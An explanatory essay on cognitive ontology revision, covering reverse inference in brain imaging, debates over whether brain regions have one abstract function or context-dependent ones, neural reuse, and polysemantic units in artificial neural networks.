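# Cognitive ontology revision, neural reuse and polysemantic network units

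## Why it is hard to say what one part of a brain or network does

A cognitive ontology is the set of mental functions, and relations among them, that a theory assumes to exist. Memory and attention are on most psychologists' lists. Some theories of reading add two separate processes for decoding print, one that sounds out the letters and one that recognises the whole word. Neuroscientists use such lists to label brain regions, and researchers label the parts of artificial neural networks in much the same way. Both groups have found that a part labelled on the basis of one experiment often responds in others that have nothing to do with the label. Some researchers blame the way their colleagues infer function from activity, and some blame the choice of which parts to label. Others blame the list and want to rewrite it, a project known as cognitive ontology revision.

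### From a task to a region and back

The idea that each mental function has its own place in the brain is about two centuries old. Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex into organs for 27 faculties, including "wit" and "love of offspring", and linked them to bumps on the head. Jean Pierre Flourens held instead that every area contributes to every kind of function. According to *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025), the methods available arguably entrenched the idea of separate places. Early researchers studied patients with brain damage, and findings such as Broca's and Wernicke's language regions seemed to show that each function had a single location.

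Brain imaging assigns functions by subtraction. A researcher scans people during an experimental task and during a control task meant to differ in only one respect, then looks at where activity differs, which is called the task contrast. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) gives the example of people who passively watch a series of pictures in one condition and press a button whenever a new picture appears in another. Subtracting the first condition from the second should leave only the activity involved in planning and executing the button press. This works only if a step can be added to a task without changing the rest of it. Poldrack and Yarkoni think this assumption, called pure insertion, is false in many and perhaps most cases. People who have to press a button will watch the pictures differently, so some of the remaining activity reflects attention.

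If a contrast does isolate one function, the researcher can say that a particular region becomes active when people exercise that function. This inference from task to region is called forward inference. For instance, pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Henson (2006) uses "forward inference" differently, to mean using different activity patterns to decide between competing theories.

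Reverse inference uses activity in a brain region to infer which function is at work. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described its usual form: region Z was active in this study; in other studies, region Z was active when people were thought to be using process X; so the people in this study were using process X. He found this pattern nearly everywhere, including in his own papers. In one experiment, people who punished cheats in an economic game showed activity in the dorsal striatum. Because other studies had tied the striatum to reward, the experimenters concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team scanned mother rats, saw more striatal activity during suckling than after cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

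Concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is at work is a logical fallacy, like concluding from a wet street that it rained. The inference would be valid only if no other process activated the region. The amygdala does not meet this condition, since learning, surprise and attention all activate it, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a methods primer, points out. Activity in a region is still some evidence of the process, and the useful question is how strong that evidence is.

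### How much evidence a busy region provides

Suppose a collection has 100 imaging studies, 10 on reading and 90 on other things, and a certain region is active in 80% of the reading studies and 60% of the others. That is 8 reading studies and 54 others, so if we know only that the region was active in a study, the chance that the study was about reading is 8 in 62, or about 13%, compared with 10% without any brain data. The region's activity is therefore only weak evidence that a study was about reading, even though the region is active in most reading studies.

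Had the region been active in only 5% of the other studies, the same 80% would have raised the estimate from 10% to 64%. What matters is how much more often the region is active with the function than without it, and not how reliably the function activates it. Bayes' rule says this in general. For a function F and activity A,

P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) / P(A)

where P(F) is the probability of the function before anyone looks at the brain (the prior), and P(A) is how often the region is active across all tasks. A region that is active in nearly everything has a large P(A), and its activity is then weak evidence for any function in particular. Researchers call such a region multifunctional when current theories class its tasks as different.

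Poldrack tested how well language processing can be inferred from activity in Broca's area, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in the area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%), so activity was about 2.3 times as likely with language as without. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. Seeing this activity would raise an initial 50% estimate of the probability of language processing to 69%, and an initial 10% estimate to 20%. Poldrack notes that the database contains only studies that researchers chose to run and enter, which are not a fair sample of everything brains do.

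In 2011 The New York Times ran an opinion piece headlined "You Love Your iPhone. Literally." that cited activity in the insular cortex as evidence. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the paper to object that insular activity could reflect any of several processes, and that in studies of decision making it accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones.

Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, argues that forward inference has problems too, not just reverse inference, and he seems to be right. If a region is active in many unrelated tasks, a contrast that happens to involve words does not justify naming the region after words. One team did this with a patch of the left fusiform gyrus, which other researchers then found to be active in picture naming and braille reading. The name was hasty even before anyone used activity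 in that patch to infer that a person was processing words.

### Where the list of functions comes in

Each of these calculations requires sorting studies by whether they involve the function. Poldrack used the database's own categories. Under "cognition" these were attention, language, memory, music, reasoning and a few others, with language divided into items such as syntax and speech. He thought these categories were too coarse to match the organisation of the mind, and concluded that strong reverse inferences would not be possible until there was a detailed cognitive ontology, perhaps one built by a consortium, as geneticists had built theirs.

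Poldrack used the phrase "cognitive ontology" roughly as a data scientist would, to mean a standard vocabulary for coding experiments. Here it means something closer to what a philosopher would mean, a claim about which functions there are. The phrase's current use goes back largely to a 2005 paper by the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston. They observed that tasks with no component in common, according to the standard theories, activate overlapping sets of regions. They argued that the problem was partly the theories' list of functions, and that better names for what each region does would let researchers predict structure from function and function from structure.

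The proposal makes some sense because psychology has never defined its categories very precisely. A biologist can identify a protein by its entry number in a public database, so every other biologist knows which molecule is meant. Poldrack and Yarkoni contrast this with their own field, where more than 1,800 papers use the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract, as if the task were known to isolate something called working memory. But after two decades of imaging, researchers have not agreed on replacement categories. One reason, according to *Language and/or memory* (2025), is that a region takes part in many functions and a function draws on many regions, so it is hard to infer from the brain what the functions ought to be.

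### The neuron for cats and cars

This difficulty might come entirely from blurry measurement. An imaging region holds an enormous number of cells, and perhaps each has one clear function. Artificial neural networks are a useful check because a researcher can read every number in them exactly, for any input. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes on the result if it is positive.

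The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) described a way to make a picture of something that strongly activates one of its neurons, by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to increase the neuron's activity. One picture can mislead, so the method can also produce several at once, with a penalty for making them alike. For one neuron, the single picture looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied pictures, some of them without eyes, suggested that "dog's head" was the wrong label and "fur texture" a better one. The neuron's responses to ordinary photographs supported this, and a spoon with the right colour and texture also activated it.

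The varied pictures for neuron 55 in the layer called mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) returned to this neuron and reported that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper called such units polysemantic neurons, meaning neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input.

There could be a hidden property common to the images that activate neuron 55, as there was with the fur. The introductory site AISafety.info explains how to check. If the neuron responded to sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, and a varied set of images that strongly activate it should include some. Instead, the images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which is why Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle shared feature. This is good evidence, but it can't be final, because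 someone may yet think of a property nobody has tried.

Olah and colleagues found many neurons in the same network that are easy to label, such as a family that detects curves at different angles. Polysemantic neurons are still a serious obstacle, because explaining a network requires following the connections between its parts. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. The problem extends beyond this one image classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

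These results show that measuring the smallest obvious part of a network exactly doesn't guarantee a clear label for what it does, though they don't show that brains work the same way. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with single cells, many of which respond to combinations of several task variables, a property called mixed selectivity. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists mixed selectivity beside polysemanticity as an issue the two fields share.

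### Three repairs and a fourth option

The philosopher of science Edouard Machery distinguishes three ways to deal with brain regions that have several functions: changing the inference, the brain units or the cognitive categories. The 100 invented studies can illustrate each one.

Changing the inference means keeping the region and the word "reading" but drawing a more careful conclusion. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience*, describe two ways of doing this. Machery's is to drop the prior and only compare hypotheses. Activity is 80% likely if the study is about reading and 60% likely if it is not, so it favours reading by four to three, and the researcher should report only that. Others would calculate the probabilities only for the kind of task in use. If the region is active in word experiments only when people read, then its activity in those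 experiments is a good sign of reading, even if other kinds of task also activate it. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, do something comparable for networks. They still interpret single neurons, but they compute for each one a list of numbers (its "reasons vector") that allows it to figure in several concepts. They then test the interpretation by intervening on the neuron and checking that the output changes as expected.

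Changing the units means asking whether the region is the right unit to study. The researcher may have lumped together two neighbouring patches, one of which is active in the reading studies and little else. Size affected Poldrack's results for Broca's area, where the ratio rose from 2.3 to 4.5 when he shrank his cube to 4 millimetres and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres. The better unit could also be larger than a region, such as a network of regions that work together. For artificial networks, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) frames the same question as how to carve a network "at its joints", and traces the early focus on single neurons to the neuroscience doctrine that the neuron is the basic unit. The popular alternative is the feature, a direction in the network's activations (roughly, a particular mixture of many neurons) that researchers take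 to represent one property. On this view neuron 55 is a poor unit to study because the network stores more features than it has neurons and the features overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

Changing the categories means re-sorting the studies while keeping the same region and the same arithmetic. Suppose that 60 of the 90 "other" studies asked people to name something they saw, and that these included 52 of the 54 in which the region was active. If they are grouped with the reading studies under a new heading, "naming what one sees", the region is active in 60 of 70 naming studies and in 2 of the remaining 30, and its activity raises the probability of naming from 70% to 97%. But this kind of re-sorting gives a vaguer conclusion than "reading", and McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, doubt that categories extracted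 from activation patterns correspond to anything psychological. The fur neuron is a small success for the same strategy in networks. A more ambitious version would need new words, because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a network may represent things that people lack the vocabulary to describe.

Researchers can look for better units or better categories so that each part gets one label, or they can stop expecting one label per part. Michael Anderson's thesis of neural reuse holds that circuits acquire new uses, often without losing their old ones. In the *Précis of After Phrenology* (2016), he argues that researchers should describe brain function along many dimensions at once. Klein would let a region have different functions in different contexts. For a network unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, researchers can list these cases and reason about each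 separately. Olah and colleagues say this is possible to some extent, though it multiplies the connections to consider.

When a label fails, the fault may be in the inference, the unit, the category, or the assumption that the unit has one function. Counts of active studies alone cannot show which. The region could be active in 62 of 100 studies because it is two patches blurred together, because it does one broad thing, or because it does several unrelated things. Telling these apart requires different evidence, such as a finer scan that splits the region, or a kind of experiment nobody has run yet, where the new label predicts activity and the old one does not.

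## One abstract function per region, or a function that depends on context

In 2000 Laurent Cohen and his colleagues compared people's brain activity when they passively looked at words and at checkerboards. A patch on the underside of the brain, in the left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, was more active for words. Cohen's team concluded that the patch identifies visual word forms, roughly the written word whether it appears as AGE or age. Other researchers adopted the name "visual word form area", which Klein calls hasty.

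Some findings soon conflicted with the name. According to Price's later review, *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, the region responded more to made-up words and pictures of objects than to real words, even though the first two have no stored word form to identify. Price and Friston's 2005 list of exceptions included naming patches of colour, as well as picture naming and braille reading. The region was also more active when people made decisions about actions than when they made decisions about size.

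### The argument for one abstract label

Price and Friston started from the components of skills such as reading, which psychologists had worked out from the behaviour of healthy people and of patients with brain damage. Imaging had revealed overlapping activations, and from these they concluded that one region can serve several functions, depending on which other regions it interacts with. They also thought that the range of functions must be limited, because a region's internal and external connections are fixed. If so, it should be possible to find a label that covers everything the region does. With such a label for each region, researchers could redescribe any task as a combination of the operations in the regions it activates. Price and Friston expected this to let structure and function predict each other.

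As Klein reads them, Price and Friston think the existing list of functions lacks sufficiently abstract ones and includes specific ones that should be removed. They think researchers should look for a "function that explains all patterns of activation" in a region. Every task that activates the word-form patch seems to require people to combine perceptual and motor information, so Price and Friston proposed "sensorimotor integration" as its function. They wanted to drop "visual word form identification" because they thought that no single area does that job and that word processing arises only when early visual areas interact with later stages of reading.

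Klein rejects this proposal, but he illustrates why someone might accept it. Many computer operating systems include a subroutine for the fast Fourier transform, which converts a signal that varies over time or space into a description in terms of frequency, or the reverse. An image-compression program uses the subroutine to find fine detail that it can discard without visible loss. An audio program uses it to separate channels of sound. The subroutine performs the same conversion every time, though someone who had seen only these two programs might say that it has two unrelated functions. Perhaps brain regions also seem to have many functions only because researchers describe what they do too specifically.

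If Price and Friston's proposal works, it solves the problem of reverse inference. They look for a function F that is performed whenever the region is active. The probability of F given activity A in that region, P(F | A), is then 1, so a researcher who sees the activity can deduce the function.

A label that applies to nearly every task makes reverse inference safe but almost uninformative. Suppose that, in the 100 invented studies where a region was active 62 times, 95 of the tasks involve some sensorimotor integration, including all 62 that activated the region. Seeing the region active then raises the probability of sensorimotor integration only from 95% to 100%. Prediction in the other direction is no better. Knowing that a task involves sensorimotor integration raises the chance that the region is active from 62% to 65%.

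### Whether the abstract label has any content

Klein grants that the word-form patch does sensorimotor integration, but he objects that nearly all of the cortex does too at some level of abstraction, and Price and Friston themselves say that other regions do it. Calling the patch a sensorimotor integrator therefore can't explain why reading activates it and not another region. It also can't help us choose between theories of reading, since it is hard to imagine one that denies that reading involves some sensorimotor integration.

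Price and Friston's defenders could reply that "sensorimotor integration" is a placeholder that further research will sharpen. Klein thinks the problem goes deeper, and illustrates it with a second analogy. The pistons in a diesel truck usually compress a mixture of fuel and air until it detonates, then pass the power on to the crankshaft. In trucks with engine brakes, the pistons also slow the truck when the driver engages the brake, by using power from the wheels to compress air in the cylinders. Both descriptions are clear and useful. But Klein says the most general description that covers both is something like "speeds the truck up, or slows it down, or keeps it steady", which also describes every other part under the hood.

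Klein's piston example is weaker than it looks because he chose a poor general description. A piston compresses gas in a cylinder whether the truck is accelerating or braking. This description covers both of his cases but doesn't apply to the radiator or the fan belt. Klein describes the Fourier subroutine in the same way, by what it does to its input rather than by what the program is for. So abstraction seems to help when the general label describes an operation, and to fail when it describes the purpose of the whole machine. Anderson similarly distinguishes a circuit's working from its uses.

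Still, Klein is right that nothing guarantees a useful general label for every region. "Sensorimotor integration", for example, describes an operation but is nearly uninformative. Price and Friston need a label that covers all of a region's activations and also excludes most other regions. A moderately general label might work for the word-form patch. *Beyond the Visual Word Form Area* (Dȩbska, Wójcik and colleagues, 2023) describes how, over some 20 years, researchers went from seeing the patch as a visual area for letters to seeing it as a region for symbolic language, whatever sense the symbols arrive by. The newer view fits braille and the naming of pictures and colours fairly well, but it is less clear why a language region should be more active when people make decisions about actions than about size.

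### When every region gets the same function

Friston has also done much to develop predictive processing, a theory that shows how general a functional label can become. On this theory, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. When a prediction is wrong, the lower level sends up a prediction error signal, and the higher level revises its prediction to make the error as small as possible. In its ambitious form, the theory explains the whole mind in terms of reducing prediction error. Perception reduces error by changing predictions, and action reduces it by moving the body until the predictions come true. The theory treats learning, attention and emotion as further ways of reducing error.

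In *Structure and function in the predictive brain*, Facchin and Viola point out that this theory, taken at face value, gives every part of the brain the same function. This takes Price and Friston's proposal to its limit, and Facchin and Viola ask whether such a label would be useful to neuroscientists. A label should help them predict which tasks will activate a region, but if the visual cortex and the motor cortex both minimise prediction error, the label gives no reason to expect the visual cortex to be more active when people look at pictures. A label should also help explain anatomy, but a shared function doesn't explain why the 180 or so areas that anatomists distinguish in each hemisphere differ.

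When a label fails, the failure should also help researchers find a better one. The fusiform face area, a nearby region that responds strongly to faces, was also active when chess experts looked at chess games, and some researchers proposed that its function was expert recognition in general. The label "minimises prediction error" can't fail in this way, so nobody can improve it by finding an exception.

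Facchin and Viola go further and argue that the theory makes the brain equipotential, as Flourens believed it was, with any part able to do the work of any other. They say that if all regions had the same function, we should expect them all to be equally active in every task. This doesn't follow, because regions with the same function can receive different inputs. Identical thermometers in different rooms give different readings, and a patch of cortex that receives signals from the eyes would be more active in visual tasks whatever algorithm it ran.

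They consider a version of this defence, on which the visual cortex minimises visual prediction error, the auditory cortex minimises auditory prediction error, and so on. They reply that several visual areas would still share one function, although only some of them respond especially to faces. Even the primary sensory areas also receive signals from other senses, and much of the frontal cortex isn't tied to a particular sense. A defender could be more exact and list each area's inputs and its place in the hierarchy, but then only those details would distinguish the areas, not the shared label.

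The shared label does sometimes explain things. The motor cortex is usually said to lack a well-developed fourth layer, though anatomists dispute this. According to predictive processing, that layer helps to carry prediction errors. If the motor cortex received those errors, it would revise its predictions to fit the body's current position, and the body would never move. Facchin and Viola therefore suggest keeping the general function and adding a specialised one for each region. In a car engine, for example, every part has the function of making the car go, but only the igniter has the function of igniting the fuel. Their proposal gives up the most ambitious form of predictive processing and Price and Friston's plan to remove the specific labels.

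### Regions whose function changes with their partners

Price and Friston had themselves supplied much of the evidence for a rival view. In *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, Friston and Price (2001) argued from anatomy that a region may specialise in one thing in one context and something else in another. Connections that run up the hierarchy, from the senses inward, mostly drive the cells they reach. Connections that run back down are more numerous and more spread out, and mostly adjust how strongly cells respond to their other inputs. A region's response to a picture therefore depends partly on what other regions are doing at the time. Friston and Price called the part of the response that does not depend on context latent specialisation, and the part that depends on other regions contextual specialisation.

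They tested this by running the same subtraction in two contexts. Six people in a scanner saw either coloured objects or coloured shapes that were not objects. In some scans they said "yes" to whatever appeared, and in others they named the object or the colour of the shape. Subtracting the activity for shapes from the activity for objects should isolate object recognition, and if pure insertion holds, the result should be the same whether or not people are naming things. But in part of the left inferior temporal cortex, activity was higher for objects than for shapes only when people were naming. An experimenter who had run only the "yes" scans would have concluded that this area is not involved in recognising objects.

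This is suggestive, but the study was small, and Friston and Price used a lenient statistical threshold that didn't correct for the many places in the brain where a difference could appear by chance. They say the experiment doesn't show which regions exerted the influence. In another experiment, people looked at degraded pictures of faces and objects. In some scans they had seen the pictures beforehand, which changed activity in the parietal cortex. An area in the right temporal lobe responded more to faces than to objects only when parietal activity was high. Friston and Price conclude that the parietal cortex was adjusting the temporal area's response, although a third region that influenced both could produce the same pattern.

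Single-cell recordings make the case more convincing because they can't mix signals from neighbouring patches. Sugase and colleagues recorded from the temporal cortex of macaques that were looking at faces and shapes. The earliest part of a cell's response distinguished monkey faces, human faces and shapes. Information about whose face it was, or what expression it had, appeared on average about 50 milliseconds later. Friston and Price think the delay is the time higher areas need to process the image and send signals back. If so, the same cell first represents any face and then a particular face or expression.

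Price later applied this idea to the word-form patch. In *The Interactive Account of ventral occipitotemporal contributions to reading*, Price and Devlin (2011) say it is difficult to find one functional label that explains all the patch's responses. They think the patch combines visual information from lower-level areas with predictions from areas that deal with sounds, meanings and actions, and that its activity also reflects any mismatch between the two.

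Price and Devlin's account explains some puzzling results. At the centre of the patch, activity is higher for a made-up word such as GHOTS than for either a string of consonants such as GHVST or the real word GHOST, and higher for GHOST than for a more common word such as GREEN. Familiarity can't explain this by itself, because activity first rises and then falls as the letters become more familiar. On their account, GHVST looks too little like a word to bring in predictions from language areas. GHOTS does bring them in, but they don't fit. The predictions fit well for GHOST and better still for GREEN.

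The patch's preferences also reverse with the task, so whether it prefers words depends on what people are doing. When people passively look at letters, activity can be higher for words than for consonant strings, but in a one-back task, where they have to notice when an item repeats, it can be higher for consonant strings. In naming tasks, activity is higher for pictures than for words. In tasks that don't call for language, it can be higher for words if the images are physically matched, though this effect may come from an area slightly further forward.

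The weakness of Price and Devlin's account is its flexibility. Activity can rise because the image is complex, because the predictions are strong, or because the two don't match, so the account can explain almost any ordering of stimuli after the fact. Their best evidence is an experiment in which a picture appeared too briefly for people to notice it, followed by a word such as LION. The word produced less activity when the picture showed a lion than when it showed something else, such as a chair. A picture of a lion doesn't look like the word LION, and people who hadn't noticed the picture couldn't have used it to form deliberate expectations. The result is therefore hard to explain without some automatic influence from areas that deal with meaning or sound.

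Learning can also change what activates the patch. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that, in sighted people scanned before and after a braille course, the patch's response to braille words read by touch rose from below zero to above zero. This counts against the word "visual" in the patch's name but is compatible with both a general label and a context-dependent function.

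Finer scans give some reason to doubt that the patch is a single region. *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space* reports an experiment that scanned 19 people with a powerful 7-tesla scanner. The researchers analysed each brain separately, without smoothing the images, and consistently found three clusters in the left hemisphere that responded selectively to words. Averaging over people and blurring neighbouring clusters may therefore account for some of the patch's apparent versatility. But the experiment compared 20 categories of shape, not different tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same clusters would respond more to pictures when people had to name them.

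Hensel, in his commentary *Poetic justice*, argues that Price and Friston's view and Klein's do not really conflict. Price and Devlin's 2011 account partly supports this. It gives the ventral occipitotemporal cortex one general job, integrating visual features with their associations, but also lets the region's contribution to reading or naming depend on the areas it is working with. They no longer claim that someone could tell from the region's activity what a person was doing.

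### Reasoning within a context

If a region's function changes with context, reverse inference is still possible as long as the context stays the same. Klein sets out the reasoning like this:

1. The function of region R in context C is F.
2. R is active in context C′.
3. C′ is C, or a part of it.
4. So the function of R in C′ is F.

Suppose the function of the word-form patch during reading is to recognise word forms. If the patch is active while someone reads the word "dog", then it is recognising a word form. Its activity during colour naming is no objection, because the premise covers only reading. Unlike the usual reverse inference, this argument is logically valid. But the premise has to hold for all reading, so if the patch merely tends to recognise word forms during reading, the conclusion is only probable.

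The philosopher Dan Burnston's contextualism is the most detailed version of the view that a region's function depends on context. His main example, in iCog's *functional localisation*, is area MT, a region of visual cortex that textbooks describe as representing motion. MT cells respond to particular directions and speeds, but over 93% also carry information about an object's rough distance. Many do so even when the object is still, and most respond to the tilt and slant of surfaces. Researchers can't keep the textbook label by dividing MT into smaller areas, because the cells that respond to depth are so numerous and so regularly arranged.

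Burnston proposes describing an area with an open-ended list of functions, each with the contexts in which the area performs it. MT represents motion in displays of moving dots, moving bars and coloured patterns, and depth in certain other displays. The neighbouring area V4 also responds to motion, colour and depth, but in different circumstances. For example, V4 represents bulges that curve towards the viewer, and MT does not. The lists therefore distinguish the two areas, which the description "minimises prediction error" could not do.

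One worry is that an open list predicts nothing, since a researcher can always add another entry. Burnston replies that the list guides research even though it isn't a law. When researchers study an area in a new context, they should start from the hypothesis that it does one of the things it is already known to do. They may find that it does one of these things, does nothing, or does something new, and they should add to the list only in the last case. This is a sensible way to run experiments, but it falls well short of what Price and Friston wanted.

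Burnston also argues against the view that MT performs one computation on different kinds of information. No single computational model describes everything MT does, and the computations general enough to cover all of it also apply to virtually every other area. Predictive processing has the same problem, and here it arises in one of the best-understood areas of the brain.

Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, takes a position in between. He borrows linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker is able to say) and performance (what the speaker actually says on some occasion). When a monkey looks at a still scene, its MT isn't signalling motion but still has the function of doing so. Barack would say that MT always has the capacity to signal both motion and depth, and that the context determines which capacity it exercises. Burnston had already considered this reply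 and found it unhelpful, because an explanation of what MT contributes on some occasion has to mention the context anyway. Barack answers that scientists also want generalisations, which have to allow for occasions when a part fails to do its job.

Much of this dispute is about the word "function". For MT, Burnston's and Barack's lists would contain the same entries. The distinction matters more when the region itself changes. A piston that is pulling a truck uphill can still brake it later, but a brain region may permanently lose a capacity after a stroke. Barack therefore separates a part's current context from the context in which it would perform a function. He notes that predicting how an area involved in pleasure will respond to opioids assumes the animal isn't addicted, since addiction can change the response.

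He applies this to an experiment on the nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in motivation. Reynolds and Berridge injected a drug that disrupts excitatory signals at various sites in the nucleus accumbens of rats, then put the rats in either quiet, home-like surroundings or noisy ones with Iggy Pop playing. At many sites in the middle of the structure, the drug led to eating and drinking in the quiet surroundings and to fearful behaviour in the noisy ones. At one end it produced appetite and at the other end fear, regardless of the surroundings.

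So even a single structure can contain some sites that need a context-dependent description and others that don't. In *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, McCaffrey makes the more general claim that brain areas, like genes and organs, differ in how they have multiple functions, and he thinks neither Price and Friston's method nor Klein's will work for all of them. This seems right, so finding a good abstract label for one region gives little reason to expect one for another.

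### Who decides which contexts are the same

Klein's argument depends on its third premise, that the new context falls within the old one. He admits that experimenters often take this for granted, and that they may be badly wrong about which contexts there are. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues found that the fusiform face area was more active when people looked at faces than at houses, and took this as evidence for a specialised face module. Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast and concluded that recognising faces and recognising houses are versions of one process with different demands. If faces and houses are separate contexts, the difference in activity is evidence of separate functions. If they are one context, it shows only that one function is more heavily engaged. The scans can't show which classification is right, because each team had already decided how to classify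 the tasks.

The same ambiguity arises in research on bilingual speakers. Some frontal areas respond differently when people process the grammar of their second language. The brain may represent the two languages differently, or it may use the same circuits less efficiently for the second.

Experimenters can make the third premise safe by describing contexts very narrowly, but then they learn little. They can't infer a region's function in reading the word "cat" from its function in reading "dog". With a broad context such as "looking at shapes on a screen", the third premise is easy to satisfy, but the first is probably false because the region does different things within that context.

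Klein's solution is to treat the network of brain regions working together at the time as the real context, and tasks as only a rough guide to it. Researchers can check whether two tasks they regard as similar activate similar networks, and should reclassify the tasks if they don't. Klein cites Lenartowicz and colleagues' study of cognitive control as one example of doing this systematically.

Klein also gives a less formal example. Moral decision tasks reliably activate a set of regions that includes the precuneus, the temporoparietal junction and part of the prefrontal cortex, and imagining oneself in someone else's place activates the same set. Klein concludes that moral reasoning is a special case of this kind of social thinking. He also rejects the claim by Greene and colleagues that different kinds of moral dilemma use different pathways, and says that the dilemmas only place different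 demands on one network.

But this argument looks much like an ordinary reverse inference, with a network in place of a region. The same network is active when people do moral tasks and when they take another's perspective, so moral reasoning is said to involve taking another's perspective. The conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the network does nothing else. Hutto, Peeters and Segundo-Ortin (2017) give a reason to doubt that networks are so specialized in *Cognitive ontology in flux*. Researchers have proposed that the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain is a network for mindreading, or working out what other people think and want. A review of imaging studies found that this network was also active when people examined their own thoughts, recalled information and reasoned under uncertainty. Moving from regions to networks doesn't remove the problem of multiple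 functions. Klein calls his reasoning an inference to the best explanation, and he concedes that its reach is probably limited.

Hutto and colleagues think Klein defines context too narrowly by limiting it to what happens inside the head. They compare a brain region to a hand, which can grasp a coffee cup, test the smoothness of a fabric or wave to a friend. To know which of these it is doing, we have to look at the situation and not only at the rest of the arm. They propose taking seriously what they call the protean brain hypothesis, that brains improvise with their parts to suit the circumstances, so regions and networks may have no stable functions.

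Hutto and colleagues' main example is mindreading. Many philosophers doubt that people usually understand one another by inferring hidden beliefs and desires. Often we respond directly to someone's expression, or they tell us why they did something. If so, researchers who look for the brain's mindreading network may be looking for the basis of something that people seldom do. This is a good reason to describe a task carefully before looking for its location in the brain, but a weaker reason to think that regions lack stable functions, since researchers could be wrong about the task whichever view of the brain is correct. Hutto and colleagues say that they are defending a possibility and have not ruled out dedicated mechanisms. It also seems unlikely that a region can take on any function at all. MT has several functions, but Barack points out that it never signals touch, and Price and Friston's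 remark about fixed connections may explain why.

Widening the context also makes Klein's problem worse. No two situations are exactly alike, so if body and surroundings count, researchers still have to decide which differences matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that several authors, including Burnston and Klein, think a list of cognitive functions can't really be separated from a list of tasks. Researchers who treat face recognition as a kind of object recognition will design different experiments from those who treat it as a separate task, and may end up with a different list of functions. So contextualism still leaves researchers with categories to revise, namely their classification of tasks.

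Identifying a context without first deciding what a region does is much easier in some fields than in others. Burnston's contexts for MT are physical properties of a display, such as whether the dots move, how far apart the two eyes' images are and what colours appear. Two laboratories can agree that they are using the same context before they agree on what MT does, and then test whether its function stays the same. Price and Devlin's contexts are instructions, such as "name this" or "press the button if the item repeats". Laboratories can also copy these exactly, although they may disagree about what people do in response. A context such as "social reasoning" is already a theory about the mind, so a researcher who uses it to fix a region's function has assumed part of the answer.

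This problem also arises within the brain. If MT's activity means motion at one moment and depth at another, the areas that receive its signals must respond differently in each case. Burnston suggests that a region might carry different kinds of information in different aspects of its activity over time, so the same burst of firing needn't stand for both. In *Getting over Atomism* he argues that scientists can explain a complex network by finding the organising principles that give its parts different functions in different contexts. If they succeed, the brain's switching mechanisms would show which contexts count as the same for a region, and researchers would no longer have to rely on their own classification of tasks.

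## Neural reuse and functional profiles in place of single functions

Anderson (2010) argued in *Neural reuse* that evolution and individual development both regularly put existing circuits to new uses, which would explain how one brain region could come to have many functions. He began with Darwin's picture of a man who builds a machine for a special purpose out of old wheels, springs and pulleys. If brains came about in a similar way, abilities such as language and arithmetic differ more in how they combine brain parts than in which parts they use.

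Neuroscientists already knew that brain tissue can take on a new function after an injury. In Anderson's account, reuse also happens in healthy brains. A circuit may gain a new use by connecting to new circuits, with little change to its own structure.

Reading has to reuse existing brain circuits, because people have been writing for only a few thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have produced a region for reading. Stanislas Dehaene, who worked with Cohen on the word-form patch, holds that learning to read takes over visual circuits that evolved for other purposes, a process he calls neuronal recycling. Anderson's massive redeployment hypothesis is about reuse during evolution. When a new ability would benefit an animal, connecting existing circuits will often take fewer changes than growing a new one.

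### The survey of 1,469 experiments

If brain regions are reused for different purposes, a typical region should be active in many kinds of task. To test this, Anderson collected 1,469 brain-imaging experiments that used the subtraction method and sorted them into eleven domains: action execution, action inhibition, action observation, vision, audition, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. He argued that the domains differ too much for similarity between them to explain this, and that subtracting the activity in control tasks should have removed most of the activity from steps that many tasks share, such as looking at a screen. He also argued that the result wasn't due to using large regions, because he got the same pattern after dividing the cortex into nearly 1,000 small ones.

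A count of nine domains out of eleven is less impressive than it sounds, because it ignores how often a region is active in each. In *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, Anderson and Pessoa (2011) later used 1,138 experiments from the same database, which reported 7,408 peaks of activity across 78 large regions. This averages about 95 peaks per region, or nearly nine per region in each domain. If the peaks had landed at random, practically every region would have been active in all eleven domains. So the count can't distinguish a region that serves many domains from one that serves a single domain and is occasionally active in others by chance.

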